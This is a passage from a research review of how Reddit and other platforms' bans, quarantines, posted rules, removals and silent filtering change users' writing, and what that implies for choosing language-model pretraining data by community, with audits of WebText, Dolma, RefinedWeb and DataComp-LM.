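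In the 2024 study, however, Cima and colleagues reported that 5% of users had toxicity scores that rose by more than 0.1 after the ban. They described this as an increase of more than 70%, which is relative to the group's median score before the ban, 0.137. A user whose score went from 0.30 to 0.41 would therefore be included, although that is an individual increase of only 37%.

Some large swings would occur by chance, since the average for a person who writes few comments is erratic. The 2025 study found the same pattern among people who stayed active throughout. It also found that changes of more than 0.25 were rarer in the comparison group (at most about 0.2% of users) than in most of the banned forums (up to almost 6%). The backlash seems real, but only 16% of former members became both more toxic and more active, so it probably added little hostile text.

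The studies disagree about whether bans drive people off Reddit. In the 2025 study, 2,577 former members left, compared with 304 people in the comparison group, which suggests that the ban caused most of the former members' departures. But the comparison group used three of Reddit's largest forums, and such people may be less likely to leave than regulars of small radical forums, even without a ban. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no extra departures among former members, but they included people who had commented in a banned forum only once, who had less reason to leave. Among the quarter of members most involved in the banned forums, the share leaving each week stayed within half a percentage point of everyone else's, though small weekly gaps can add up over six months.

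Di Lizia and Shevchenko come closest to separating changes in how people write from moves to other forums. When they compared each person's comments with that person's earlier comments anywhere on Reddit, slurs fell by 0.38 per thousand comments. The fall was 0.30 when they compared only comments in the same subreddit, so moving to politer forums accounts for only about a fifth of the change. Comparing former members with other people in the same discussion thread also gave a fall of 0.30, so stricter moderation of whole subreddits is an unlikely explanation.

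The reported 20% reduction in slur use is relative to the average for all commenters, 1.86 slurs per thousand comments. Former members averaged 3.81, so the reduction is about 8% to 10% of their own usage.

The pair suggest that the banned forums' norms had been influencing what members wrote elsewhere. As evidence, they note that the fall took about ten weeks and was largest for the kinds of slur that members had seen most in the banned forums. But people who had spent much of their time in those forums changed no more than occasional visitors did, which is hard to explain if exposure was the cause.

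Their most useful figures for a curator are from before the ban, when the average member used 12.7 slurs per thousand comments inside the banned forums and 4.9 elsewhere. Among those who wrote at least 50 comments, the figures were 9.5 and 5.1. The same people wrote differently in different places, so the community label provides information that the author's name does not. This supports the first premise of the proposal, at least for extreme communities.

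It also shows how little of these people's writing the label covers. In the 2024 dataset, the regulars wrote 2.2 million comments inside the banned forums before the ban and 8.2 million elsewhere. Excluding the banned forums would have left nearly four-fifths of their text in a corpus. (The true share is somewhat lower, because the archive lacks the forums' last weeks.)

Communities also reacted differently. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2021) tracked each forum's 100 most active members and 1,000 others for 60 days before and after the same ban. It measured their use of the 100 uncommon words most typical of each forum, rather than hate speech. In all 15 forums, the most active members cut their commenting more than the others did. Most groups used less of their forum's vocabulary, but members of the dark-humour forums changed little. Members of the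 extreme right-wing forums changed most. The vocabulary count covers all of a member's comments, so it may include some deleted text, and it is a better measure of whether a group's jargon survived than of whether its members became more civil.

### Quarantines

A quarantine leaves the community open, so researchers can compare its text before and after. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, in September 2018 and r/The_Donald in June 2019. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) analyzed about 11 million posts from the two forums, covering six months on each side of the quarantines. The study fitted a trend to the months before each quarantine, extended it past the quarantine and measured how far the actual figures departed from it. It then checked whether the change in each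 forum was unusual compared with changes in 100 similar subreddits.

After quarantine, the number of newcomers dropped by 80% in r/TheRedPill and 58% in r/The_Donald. Posting fell by 52% in r/TheRedPill but hardly changed in r/The_Donald. Newcomers also declined significantly in 89 of r/TheRedPill's comparison subreddits and 63 of r/The_Donald's, so the quarantines may not have caused the whole drop, although the declines in the two quarantined forums were unusually large.

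The team found no significant change in the use of 1,300 misogynistic terms in r/TheRedPill or 100 racist terms in r/The_Donald. Word lists miss hostility expressed in ordinary words, but most of the posts they caught were hostile. In samples of 100 such posts from each community, 87 from r/TheRedPill were misogynistic and 82 from r/The_Donald were racist. The counts pool everyone who posted, so a stable average could hide offsetting changes, such as some members leaving while others became more hostile. This matters less to a curator, because the pooled text would go into the corpus.

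Cima and colleagues report that two studies by Trujillo and Cresci found that r/The_Donald's activity and toxicity fell after its quarantine and later restrictions, but its members became more politically polarised and the news they shared became less factual. A curator who looked only at toxicity would have rated the later text as better.

### A dataset of 25 interventions

Most of these studies cover one or two events and use different time windows and measures. *The Big Ban Theory* puts 25 interventions from 2015 to 2023 into a common format, with 38.7 million messages from 339,125 users. The interventions are 15 bans, six quarantines, two bans followed by a move to Voat (a site modelled on Reddit) and two periods of post removals.

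For each intervention, the dataset follows people who had posted at least ten messages in the affected community in the preceding three months. It divides their messages by place, inside or outside the community, and by time, the three months before or after:

| Intervention | Inside, before | Inside, after | Outside, before | Outside, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Yes | Cannot exist | Yes | Yes |
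| Quarantine or post removals | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ban and move to Voat | Yes | Cannot exist | No | Yes, on Voat |

Activity fell after almost every intervention, but this is weak evidence that the interventions caused the decline. The dataset has no comparison groups, and people chosen because they were recently active will tend to become less active anyway. In the 2025 study of the mass ban, the comparison group's comments fell by 28% although nobody had banned their forums. About half of the dataset's messages also come from one forum, r/AskReddit, and the bans include r/GunsForSale and r/DarkNetMarkets, whose problem was illegal trade more than hostility.

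A curator could also use the dataset to compare what the same people wrote inside and outside each of the 15 banned communities over the same three months. Scoring both sets of text for hostility, or for willingness to concede a point, would show how much worse the banned community's text was than its members' other text, without estimating what the ban caused. Comparing the gap across all 15 would also show whether it depends on why Reddit closed the community.

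### Moves to other sites

Some communities rebuild outside Reddit. *The Big Ban Theory* matches 991 members of r/fatpeoplehate and 533 members of r/greatawakening to accounts with the same names on Voat. The r/fatpeoplehate members wrote 111,751 comments in their subreddit in the three months before its ban and 39,427 in its Voat replacement in the three months after, a fall of 65%. The r/greatawakening members' comments fell by 71%, from 56,780 to 16,344. These counts include only people who moved to Voat and kept their usernames.

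After a ban, a community that moves to a new platform may write less, but what it writes may be worse. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied communities that moved in this way. According to a summary by Cima and colleagues, most of the people who moved became much less active, but some became more toxic and more radical. Cima and colleagues also summarise a study of people who moved from Twitter to Gettr, which found that politically polarised users were less toxic on the smaller site, probably because they met fewer opponents there. A community can therefore have a low toxicity score because its members meet few opponents, and a model trained on its text might learn little about how to treat people who disagree.

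When a banned community moves to another website, a training corpus drawn from the whole web can still include its text. A moderator of r/The_Donald told members to bookmark an outside site seven months before Reddit banned the forum, and members of r/GenderCritical set up their own site, which lasted until 2025. Excluding subreddits by name would miss both sites, and the website blocklists that some corpora already use would help only if somebody kept them up to date.

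### Can a ban date mark which text to keep?

A ban date can't separate what a sanctioned community's members wrote while it was in good standing from what they wrote later, because all of the community's text comes from before the ban. A developer who wanted to keep only the earlier text would have to work out when the forum went bad. The ban date is little help with this, since it often reflects a change in the platform's rules. Reddit closed about 2,000 forums on one day in 2020 because it had just rewritten its policy, and those forums are very unlikely to have all gone bad that week.

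A quarantined forum has text from before and after the quarantine, but in the two forums that researchers examined, the rate of hateful words was the same in both periods. After the mass ban, former members' comments elsewhere improved by between 4% and 10%, depending on the measure, which is too little to justify keeping the later comments and discarding the earlier ones.

A forum's archive can end before its users stopped posting. For the forums in the mass ban, the usual copy of Reddit contains almost nothing posted after early April 2020, almost three months before Reddit closed them. Cima and colleagues took this to mean that several had already gone quiet or been shut. Di Lizia and Shevchenko say instead that the archive collected comments two to three months late, and that Reddit cut off access to the forums before the archive could catch up.

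A ban is more useful as a judgment on the whole community, in which case the result depends on when the developer consults the record. A moderation history ending in May 2020 would have shown no ban for r/ChapoTrapHouse or r/GenderCritical, while one ending in July would have shown both bans, even though the forums' text would have been nearly identical. A developer who selects by sanctions should therefore use the latest record available and apply it to everything the community ever posted.

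## Experiments on posted rules, guidance, removals and filtering

A community's archive can become more civil because its members write differently or because moderators and filters hide more of what they write. Researchers have trouble separating these causes when they study bans, but they can test smaller measures more easily. They have randomly assigned posted rules, drafting prompts and filters to some threads or users. Where they couldn't randomise, they have compared people who received different treatment largely by chance.

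### Rules and prompts before posting

In 2016 r/science had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who removed roughly half of newcomers' comments. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment run with those moderators, in which a program posted a message at the top of randomly chosen discussions for 29 days. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and off-topic comments, and mentioned how many moderators there were. The moderators changed their settings so that they couldn't tell which discussions had the message, which kept them from judging comments there more kindly.

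The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average.

The increase in newcomers' comments makes the increase in compliance hard to interpret. Matias points out that the message may have changed how newcomers wrote or which people chose to comment. Suppose a set of discussions would have drawn 100 newcomers' comments without the message, 52.5 of them compliant. With the message, it draws 170, of which about 103 (60.5%) comply. If the original 100 comments were unchanged, a 72% compliance rate among the extra 70 would account for the whole improvement. That rate is quite possible if the message attracted people who like strict moderation.

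In the same calculation, the number of rule-breaking comments rises from 47.5 to about 67, so moderators have more to remove even though newcomers comply more often. In an initial analysis, Matias (2016) did find 36% more removals in ordinary discussions with the message. He also found that compliance among all commenters, including regulars, rose by only 2.2 percentage points, a figure more relevant to someone collecting the whole archive. In 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, a longer message reduced newcomers' comments by about 65%. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that posted rules may not work the same way everywhere.

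Reddit's Post Guidance feature gives its advice later, while a person is drafting a post. Moderators write rules that match patterns in the text, and when a draft breaks one, Reddit shows a message or blocks the submission. For instance, a rule in r/AskReddit can block any title that doesn't end in a question mark. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* reports a trial in 33 subreddits whose moderators had adopted the feature. Over 35 days in the summer of 2023, 97,616 people entered the trial when they started a post on Reddit's desktop site. Half of them, chosen at random, had the feature, and the researchers followed each person for 28 days.

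| Posts | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Removed | 30,232 | 21,995 |
| Left up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

In the trial, the feature increased surviving posts by an estimated 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 11.2%). However, most of the fall in removals came from a drop in submissions. There were 8,237 fewer removed posts but only 1,259 more surviving ones, so submissions fell by 6,978. Some people probably gave up, and others may have submitted an acceptable post the first time instead of having to fix a removed one and resubmit it.

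Some people also seem to have used the prompts to get around the rules. AutoModerator removals fell by 34.9%, but removals by human moderators didn't. Among people who submitted something, human removals rose by 17.7%. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the feature affected who submitted. Still, the rise fits the researchers' suspicion that some users learned which word triggered a rule and disguised it.

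The trial shows that people will adjust a post in response to a specific prompt, but such rules can mostly enforce only format or topic. The paper gives "be kind" as an example of a rule that simple patterns can't capture. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (Grüning and Kamin, 2025) summarises two experiments that deal more directly with civility. When Twitter asked people to reconsider a reply that contained harmful language, they sent 6% fewer offensive tweets. A similar prompt from OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections, increased civil comments by 12.5%.

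Their review draws on a library of designs that have evidence of success, so it will tend to miss designs that failed, as some have. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, randomly assigned 520 people in the United States to six private Reddit communities, where they discussed politics for four weeks. Two of the communities received reminders to stay civil, which did not reduce toxicity. With so few communities, and an average toxicity score of only 0.11, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven kinds of message on 4,081 people using a simulated news feed. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content, although engaging with a post is different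 from writing one.

Differences in enforcement may be one reason for the mixed results. The r/science message told newcomers what would happen to a bad comment and how many people were watching for one. Oswald and colleagues only asked participants to be civil, and they suggest that removing or penalising toxic comments might have produced the intended effect.

### Removals that authors learn about

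Members of r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to change their minds, and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. This makes the forum an obvious source of pretraining data for a developer who wants a model to concede good points. When moderators remove a comment, they usually reply with the reason and explain how to appeal. A third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban.

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied whether removing a member's comment improves what that member writes next. Members' rule-breaking had been rising before the removed comment, so it might have fallen again even if moderators had not intervened.

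The team got around this by using moderators' delays. In about 40% of cases, the offending comment stayed up for more than two hours, and some commenters kept posting in the meantime. The team compared each commenter's last comment before the removal with the first one after it. It then subtracted the change in a comparison group over the same period, as the difference-in-differences studies of bans did. The comparison group was similar members whose own offending comments were still up.

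Removal made commenters less likely to break the rules in their next comment, both in other threads (775 matched pairs) and in the thread where the removal happened (1,139 pairs). This drop was significantly larger than the change among members whose comments had not yet been removed. The team found no reliable effect on swearing, votes or the chance of winning a delta.

These results exclude anyone who quit the forum, and members who had comments removed by moderators were somewhat more likely to quit. They also cover only people who commented during the delay.

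Facebook data gives a better idea of how long the effect lasts. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million comments that US adults posted in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored every comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author.

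Comments just above a threshold are nearly identical to those just below it, so a sudden difference in what their authors do next probably comes from the sanction. The score didn't settle every case, because user reports could bring down a low-scoring comment and other systems could spare a high-scoring one. The researchers corrected for this by dividing one jump by another:

effect of deletion = jump in later violations at the threshold ÷ jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

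Suppose that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70%, and that authors just above it commit 0.06 fewer violations than those just below. Deletion then prevents 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12 violations per author.

The actual estimate was also 0.12 fewer violations in the seven days after a deletion, for people without recent violations. That is about half the average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. Part of the drop came from writing less, since deletion also cut their comments by 4.6 from an average of 13. The share of their comments that broke the rules fell from roughly 1.8% to 1.3%. Over 28 days, the effect on the number of comments was no longer detectable, but people still had 0.19 fewer violations. They seem to have resumed commenting while breaking the rules less than before. But a "violation" is a comment that Facebook hid or deleted, so the count would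 also fall if people learned to phrase threats in ways its systems missed.

Hiding had no detectable effect on commenters. The 95% confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 0.011 violations in seven days, which is less than a tenth of the effect of deletion. The comparison is imperfect because the hidden comments had lower scores, and a harsher threshold might have produced a different result. The obvious difference is that people whose comments Facebook deleted received a warning. Grüning and Kamin suggest that removal may work only when the author receives an explanation and a chance to appeal. They also cite a study of millions of Reddit posts in which people who received a reason for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed.

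Deletion also affected people who received no warning. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it prevented 0.95 later violations, compared with an average of 1.5 violations in threads just below the threshold. The effect was still 0.88 when the researchers excluded the original author's comments. Other users had no sign that anything had been deleted, so they can't have learned a rule from it. They probably had one less provocation to answer. Deleting a comment early enough in a short thread can therefore improve what others write, though Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no such effect from hiding comments or in longer threads.

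### Silent filtering

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours where people join with their real names and addresses. Each trial had 100,000 members. In both, the treatment group had offensive content filtered out of view, while the control group saw everything.

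The first trial ran in the United States in 2022. Nextdoor hid a comment if at least one member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a classifier predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had already read a comment before Nextdoor hid it, so the filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%. Over the next 30 days, none of 11 other measures changed significantly. These included visits, the number of posts and comments that members wrote, and the number that other members reported as offensive.

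The second trial began in November 2023, with English-speaking members in four countries. This time Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them and hid anything with a toxicity score of 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%. Over 60 days, the filter again had no significant effect on visits, on how much members wrote or on how often they wrote something offensive. The average toxicity of the comments they read fell slightly.

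The 95% cut removed little, because members of the control group viewed about 1,700 posts for every offensive one. The filter barely changed what most people read, so a large change in how they wrote would have been surprising.

The trials are also less informative about offensive writing than their size suggests. Grüning and Katsaros say they could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. In the second trial, members averaged 0.002 offensive comments, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The smallest such effect is therefore a change of 0.001, or half the average, and a drop of a quarter in offensive comments could have gone unnoticed. The evidence on participation is stronger because ordinary posts and comments are much more common than offensive ones.

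The researchers suggest that filtering didn't change behaviour because people never found out that their offensive posts were hidden. But the trials randomised who had content hidden from them. An offensive post was hidden from the treatment group whichever group its author was in, so the trials tested whether people write differently when they see less hostility. The Facebook study tested whether people change when a platform hides their own comments. Neither found an effect, and the Facebook result is better evidence about how hiding comments affects the people who wrote them.

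The experiments suggest that people change how they write when they learn something specific they can act on, such as a rule that applies to their draft or why moderators removed their last comment. A silent filter gives the author no such information, so it mostly changes what other people see.

### How long the effects last and whether they carry over

Most of these experiments followed people for two months or less. The longest follow-up tracked a subsample of 40,000 Nextdoor members for 200 days after the filter began, with similar results. None of the experiments can show what happens when a community explains and enforces its rules for ten years, the kind of history a developer would hope to exploit. Habits could build up over that time, or people could stop noticing the rules.

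There is also little evidence that people carry improved habits into other communities. The Post Guidance trial measured behavior only in the subreddit where people entered the trial. Oswald and colleagues collected their participants' comments elsewhere on Reddit and found an average toxicity of 0.14, compared with 0.11 inside the study. But inside the study, participants discussed assigned topics and knew that researchers were watching, so the difference can't be attributed to moderation.

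A measure that works in one community may not work in another. Post Guidance increased the number of surviving posts in some subreddits and reduced it in others, although many of these estimates were too uncertain to interpret. The moderators in that trial had volunteered, and r/science and r/ChangeMyView both have unusually active moderators.

### Consequences for choosing training data

A filtered archive can look civil even if the community's members aren't. Suppose members of one forum write 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them hostile, and a filter silently hides 900 of the hostile ones. Members of another forum have learned the rules and write 9,100 comments, 100 of them hostile, and nothing is hidden. Both archives contain 9,100 comments, about 1.1% of them hostile.

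If a developer only wants clean text, the two archives are equally good, because a language model learns from the text and not from its authors' tempers. But a developer who wants a model to handle disagreement well needs examples of people doing so. The second forum's archive presumably includes calm replies from members who felt provoked. In the first forum, many provoked members replied with insults, which the filter hid, leaving gaps in the conversation. Its members may also be more hostile in ways that the filter doesn't catch, such as sarcasm or deliberate misreading. No experiment has tested whether models trained on the two kinds of archive would behave differently.

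Filtering can also make it unclear what the archive contains. Facebook and Nextdoor let readers switch hidden comments back on. A crawler that collects only the default view would get the civil version of a discussion, while one that collects every comment would also get the hidden ones.

These experiments are another reason to distrust removal counts. The r/science message and Post Guidance both raised the share of contributions that complied with the rules, but removals rose with the r/science message and fell with Post Guidance. A developer who treated fewer removals as a sign of better behaviour would therefore have rated r/science lower after it posted its rules.

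It may be more useful to record *how* a community moderates: whether it shows rules before people post, warns them about problems in a draft and explains its removals. Some of this is public. For example, a developer could use the removal explanations that Zhou and colleagues collected to identify many communities that provide them. But well-behaved communities may be more likely to adopt these practices, so a developer would still need to check whether communities that explain their removals have better surviving text than similar communities that don't.

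## Audits of corpora that already select by source

Developers have used online communities to choose training text since at least 2019. They have relied on Reddit's votes, lists of banned subreddits, lists of blocked websites and, in one case, a single subreddit's best answers. These rules are similar to the proposal but cruder, and researchers have closely examined what a few of them included or excluded.

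### Web pages that Reddit users upvoted

OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, from links on Reddit. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain that Common Crawl contained too much unintelligible text and that sorting it by hand would have been too expensive. They instead collected the pages behind every Reddit link with at least 3 karma (upvotes minus downvotes), which they took as a sign that other users had found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny". The 45 million links, none later than December 2017, yielded slightly over eight million documents after cleaning.

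*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI also used a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits. This was an early form of community-level selection, but it differed from the proposal because the documents were the linked pages, mostly from outside Reddit. The blocklist therefore filtered pages by who shared them rather than who wrote them. It could exclude a calm newspaper report because a hostile forum had linked to it, and let in an angry article that a polite forum had upvoted.

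### Tracing GPT-2's data back to subreddits

Gehman and colleagues compared WebText with OpenWebText, an open replica that other researchers had built with the same vote threshold but without the blocklist. Like WebText, the replica has about eight million documents, and its makers published each document's address. Gehman's team used an archive of Reddit posts to find which subreddits had shared these addresses, then checked those subreddits against a public list of banned and quarantined ones. At least 212,000 documents, or 3%, had been shared in a listed subreddit, and these were toxic considerably more often than the rest.

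WebText doesn't include its documents' URLs, so the team could trace only documents that also appeared in the replica. They searched for near-identical text and found at least 2.3 million such documents, about 29% of the corpus. At least 63,000 of these had appeared in banned or quarantined subreddits, including 40,000 in r/The_Donald and 4,000 in r/WhiteRights.

Those 63,000 make up 2.7% of the traceable documents, about the same share as in the whole replica. If OpenAI's blocklist had caught most of what these communities shared, the figure should have been much lower. One likely reason it wasn't is that Reddit did not quarantine r/The_Donald until June 2019, a year and a half after WebText's last link, so even a complete list of sanctioned communities from 2017 would have missed the source of most of these documents. Another is that people post the same link in several subreddits, so a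 page could have entered WebText through a permitted one.

The audit found that 4.3% of documents in WebText had a toxicity score of at least 0.5, compared with 2.1% in the replica, which had no blocklist. This doesn't show that the blocklist failed, because the two corpora cover different periods and have less than a third of their documents in common. OpenAI also did its own cleaning and, according to Gehman and colleagues, filtered for offensive words. Excluding offensive subreddits is very unlikely to have doubled the share of toxic documents, so some other difference probably did, and it may be hiding any reduction in toxicity from the blocklist.

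The gap also depends on which kind of objectionable text one counts. The same service scored the documents on eight labels:

| Label | Share of replica | Share of WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Toxicity | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Profanity | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Insult | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Identity attack | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Threat | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Flirtation | 7.9% | 4.3% |

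WebText has a smaller share of threats, identity attacks and flirtation than the replica. Its figures are also oddly uniform, all between 4.1% and 5.0%. One group of documents may have scored high on every label, or the two corpora may have been extracted or scored differently. Neither explanation would have much to do with subreddits.

To isolate the blocklist's effect, researchers would need to process the same links with and without it. The effect would probably be small, because only 3% of the replica's documents come from banned and quarantined subreddits. If 10% of those documents were toxic, nearly five times the overall rate, removing all documents from those subreddits would lower the toxic share of the corpus from 2.1% to about 1.9%.

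Gehman and colleagues found a similar pattern for news websites. Sites with lower reliability ratings from outside sources tended to have a larger share of toxic documents (a rank correlation of −0.35). A source's reputation therefore helps predict the tone of its text, though a correlation of that size leaves many exceptions.

GPT-2 is obsolete, and the audit is now mainly of historical interest. It was possible only because a public replica of the model's training corpus existed, and few developers of newer models release anything comparable.

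### Dolma's list of excluded subreddits

Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, comes much closer to the proposal because it contains text that Reddit users wrote. It has about three trillion tokens, of which 80 to 90 billion come from Reddit posts and comments written between December 2005 and March 2023 (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024).

The Dolma team excluded everything from 26,123 subreddits, which it identified by merging several lists of banned subreddits and adding any subreddit in which more than 10% of posts had an adult-content tag. It also dropped individual posts and comments that moderators had removed. Dolma is an exception in this respect, because documented methods generally don't use moderation records. In the weighting formula, w is 0 for the listed communities and 1 for all others.

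The part of the list that merges earlier lists of bans does not distinguish forums by why Reddit closed them. The other part, the 10% rule, concerns sex and gore more than hostility, and it is severe. Dolma already drops every post that its author tagged as adult, so the rule only adds the removal of untagged text. In a subreddit where 11% of posts have the tag, the rule discards the other 89% too. Some of that text may be explicit, since people forget to tag their posts, but a forum about sexual health or recovery from abuse could also cross the threshold.

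Dolma's other rules matter at least as much for a developer interested in dispositions. The team kept only comments with at least 500 characters and at least 3 net votes. To decide how to turn branching discussions into training text, they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on three versions: each post and comment as a separate document, comments from a thread joined into a dialogue, and whole threads with the opening post. Separate documents gave the best results on their tests, possibly because the formatting needed to join comments hurt performance.

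Those tests covered skills such as answering questions and common-sense reasoning, not behaviour in a disagreement. A comment such as "You're right, I misread it" is far too short to be included in Dolma, and a longer concession would appear without the argument that prompted it. Soldaini and colleagues also note that low votes are common deep inside a thread, which is where a long disagreement would end. Because Dolma breaks up exchanges, no weighting of communities could recover habits that are visible only across a whole exchange.

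### Collecting text from banned communities

Other researchers have used ban lists to find hostile text instead of excluding it. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) wanted a model that detected abuse better. They collected whole communities because searching for swear words would have missed abuse in ordinary language. Unlike Dolma's team, they selected only subreddits that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content, which gave them 1,492,740 messages (about 44 million tokens) from January 2012 to June 2015.

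Only 260,815 of the messages, about 17%, contained a word from a list of strongly offensive terms, so a word list and a community ban select very different sets of text. Nobody labelled the messages individually, and the other 83% could include abuse that uses none of the listed words, harmless chat or both. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a banned community's text is abusive.

The team then continued training BERT, an older type of language model that learns by filling in missing words, on the messages for 100 passes. When they asked the original model to complete "Women are ...", its top suggestions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included". The retrained model, HateBERT, suggested three insults about intelligence. They next gave both models the same further training on three collections of labelled tweets. HateBERT had a higher F1 score than BERT on all three, with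 0.809 compared to 0.803 for offensive language, 0.765 compared to 0.727 for abusive language, and 0.516 compared to 0.480 for hate speech against women and migrants.

Text chosen only by its community's ban can thus change what a model predicts. But this training concentrated on the banned communities' messages and repeated them a hundred times, while a pretraining corpus would mix them with trillions of other tokens. Caselli and colleagues also report that HateBERT leaned towards the language of r/fatpeoplehate, and they gathered about 1.3 million more messages to balance the collection. If a developer excludes or downweights communities, one or two large forums could likewise account for most of the effect.

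### Blocked websites

RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, uses a much longer list, but of websites. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, started with a public blocklist of about 4.6 million domains, designed for universities. Almost 99% of the entries are adult sites. Most of the rest are phishing and malware sites, and only 390 cover hate, racism and the like. Another 244 are chat sites, which the list blocks as a category, however well they are moderated.

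The team tested the list on 832 million web pages, and it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. Matches per domain ranged from one page to about 79,000. The team inspected every domain with more than 4,000 matches and found that some were harmless, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms. Fewer than 100 of the list's 4.6 million entries were such mistakes, but they accounted for a significant part of the pages the list removed because each of these sites had thousands of pages.

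An error rate per entry can therefore be misleading. A list of 10,000 forums with 50 mistakes has an error rate of 0.5%. But if each wrongly listed forum has 20,000 pages and each of the others has 200, the mistakes account for one million of the roughly three million pages removed. A developer who selects by community should check the largest exclusions first, as Penedo and colleagues did. Their check would still have left wrongly listed sites with fewer than 4,000 matches on the list.

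Selecting by whole site is also too coarse for blogging platforms, where one entry on the list may remove thousands of unrelated writers. A site's absence from a corpus may also reflect a good opinion of it. RefinedWeb excludes all of Reddit, which has the same structure as a blogging platform. Penedo and colleagues blocked reddit.com, along with Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Hacker News, because other developers treated these sites as high-quality sources and might want to add them separately.

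The team preferred to judge pages by their addresses because classifiers that judge the text can remove too much writing by minorities, and word lists applied to the text can remove too many legal and medical pages. They still scored each address by the words in it. One blatantly pornographic term blocked a page, while milder words such as "webcam" counted only if at least two appeared.

### One subreddit as a template for the web

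The DataComp-LM classifier chooses pages from elsewhere on the web partly by their resemblance to r/ExplainLikeImFive's top answers. *DataComp-LM* (2024) trained fastText classifiers on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples, and kept the top-scoring 10% of web pages. It then trained models with seven billion parameters on those pages and averaged their accuracy over 22 tests, rescaled so that 0 matches random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

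| Positive examples for the classifier | Average score |
|---|---|
| r/ExplainLikeImFive answers and synthetic instructions | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

Of the four templates, pages that Reddit users had linked to were the worst, and a mixture that included one subreddit's top answers was the best. Approval from Reddit as a whole seems a weaker guide than approval within a community with a clear purpose. But the winning mixture also contained synthetic instructions and answers, and the comparison has no classifier trained on the subreddit alone, so the subreddit's contribution is unknown. The tests also measured only knowledge and reasoning, not dispositions.

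A smaller experiment in *DataComp-LM* also suggests that selecting pages by popularity can make training data worse. Keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, which measures how prominently other pages link to a page, gave a score of 26.1, compared with 27.5 without that filter.

The classifier may also have learned the wrong feature of its template. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier in the same way and examined documents that it had given almost no chance of being high quality. Many were well written and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. A developer who used a civil forum as a template could similarly end up with pages that share the forum's topics or layout but not its civility.

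Other corpora have adopted this template. *GneissWeb* (2025), an open corpus, uses the DataComp-LM classifier and a second one that scores educational value. r/ExplainLikeImFive therefore influences which other web pages enter GneissWeb, even if none of the subreddit's own text does. Olmo 3, from the institute that made Dolma, takes most of its text from crawled web pages. Forum posts probably reach it mainly through that crawl, where they go through the same page-level filters as everything else.

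### Ranking sources by their effect on models

The rules so far depend on what voters, platform staff or the maintainers of a list think of a source. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, instead rank web domains using 90 public language models. They measured how well each model predicted text from tens of thousands of domains. A domain ranks high if the models that predict its text well also tend to score well on a benchmark. The method then takes all the text from the top domain, then the next, until it has enough text.

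This method selects whole sources by a measured number rather than by reputation. The team got slightly better results by training a page-level classifier on the chosen domains than by using the domains directly. In their first experiments, with 160-million-parameter models, this classifier roughly matched the DataComp-LM classifier without hand-picked good examples.

In principle, a developer could replace the benchmark with a measure of civility and the domains with subreddits. The ranking would then show whether more civil models are better at predicting text from communities with better moderation records. But this would only be a correlation, and post-training could have shaped the models' civility more than their pretraining text did.

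### What developers disclose

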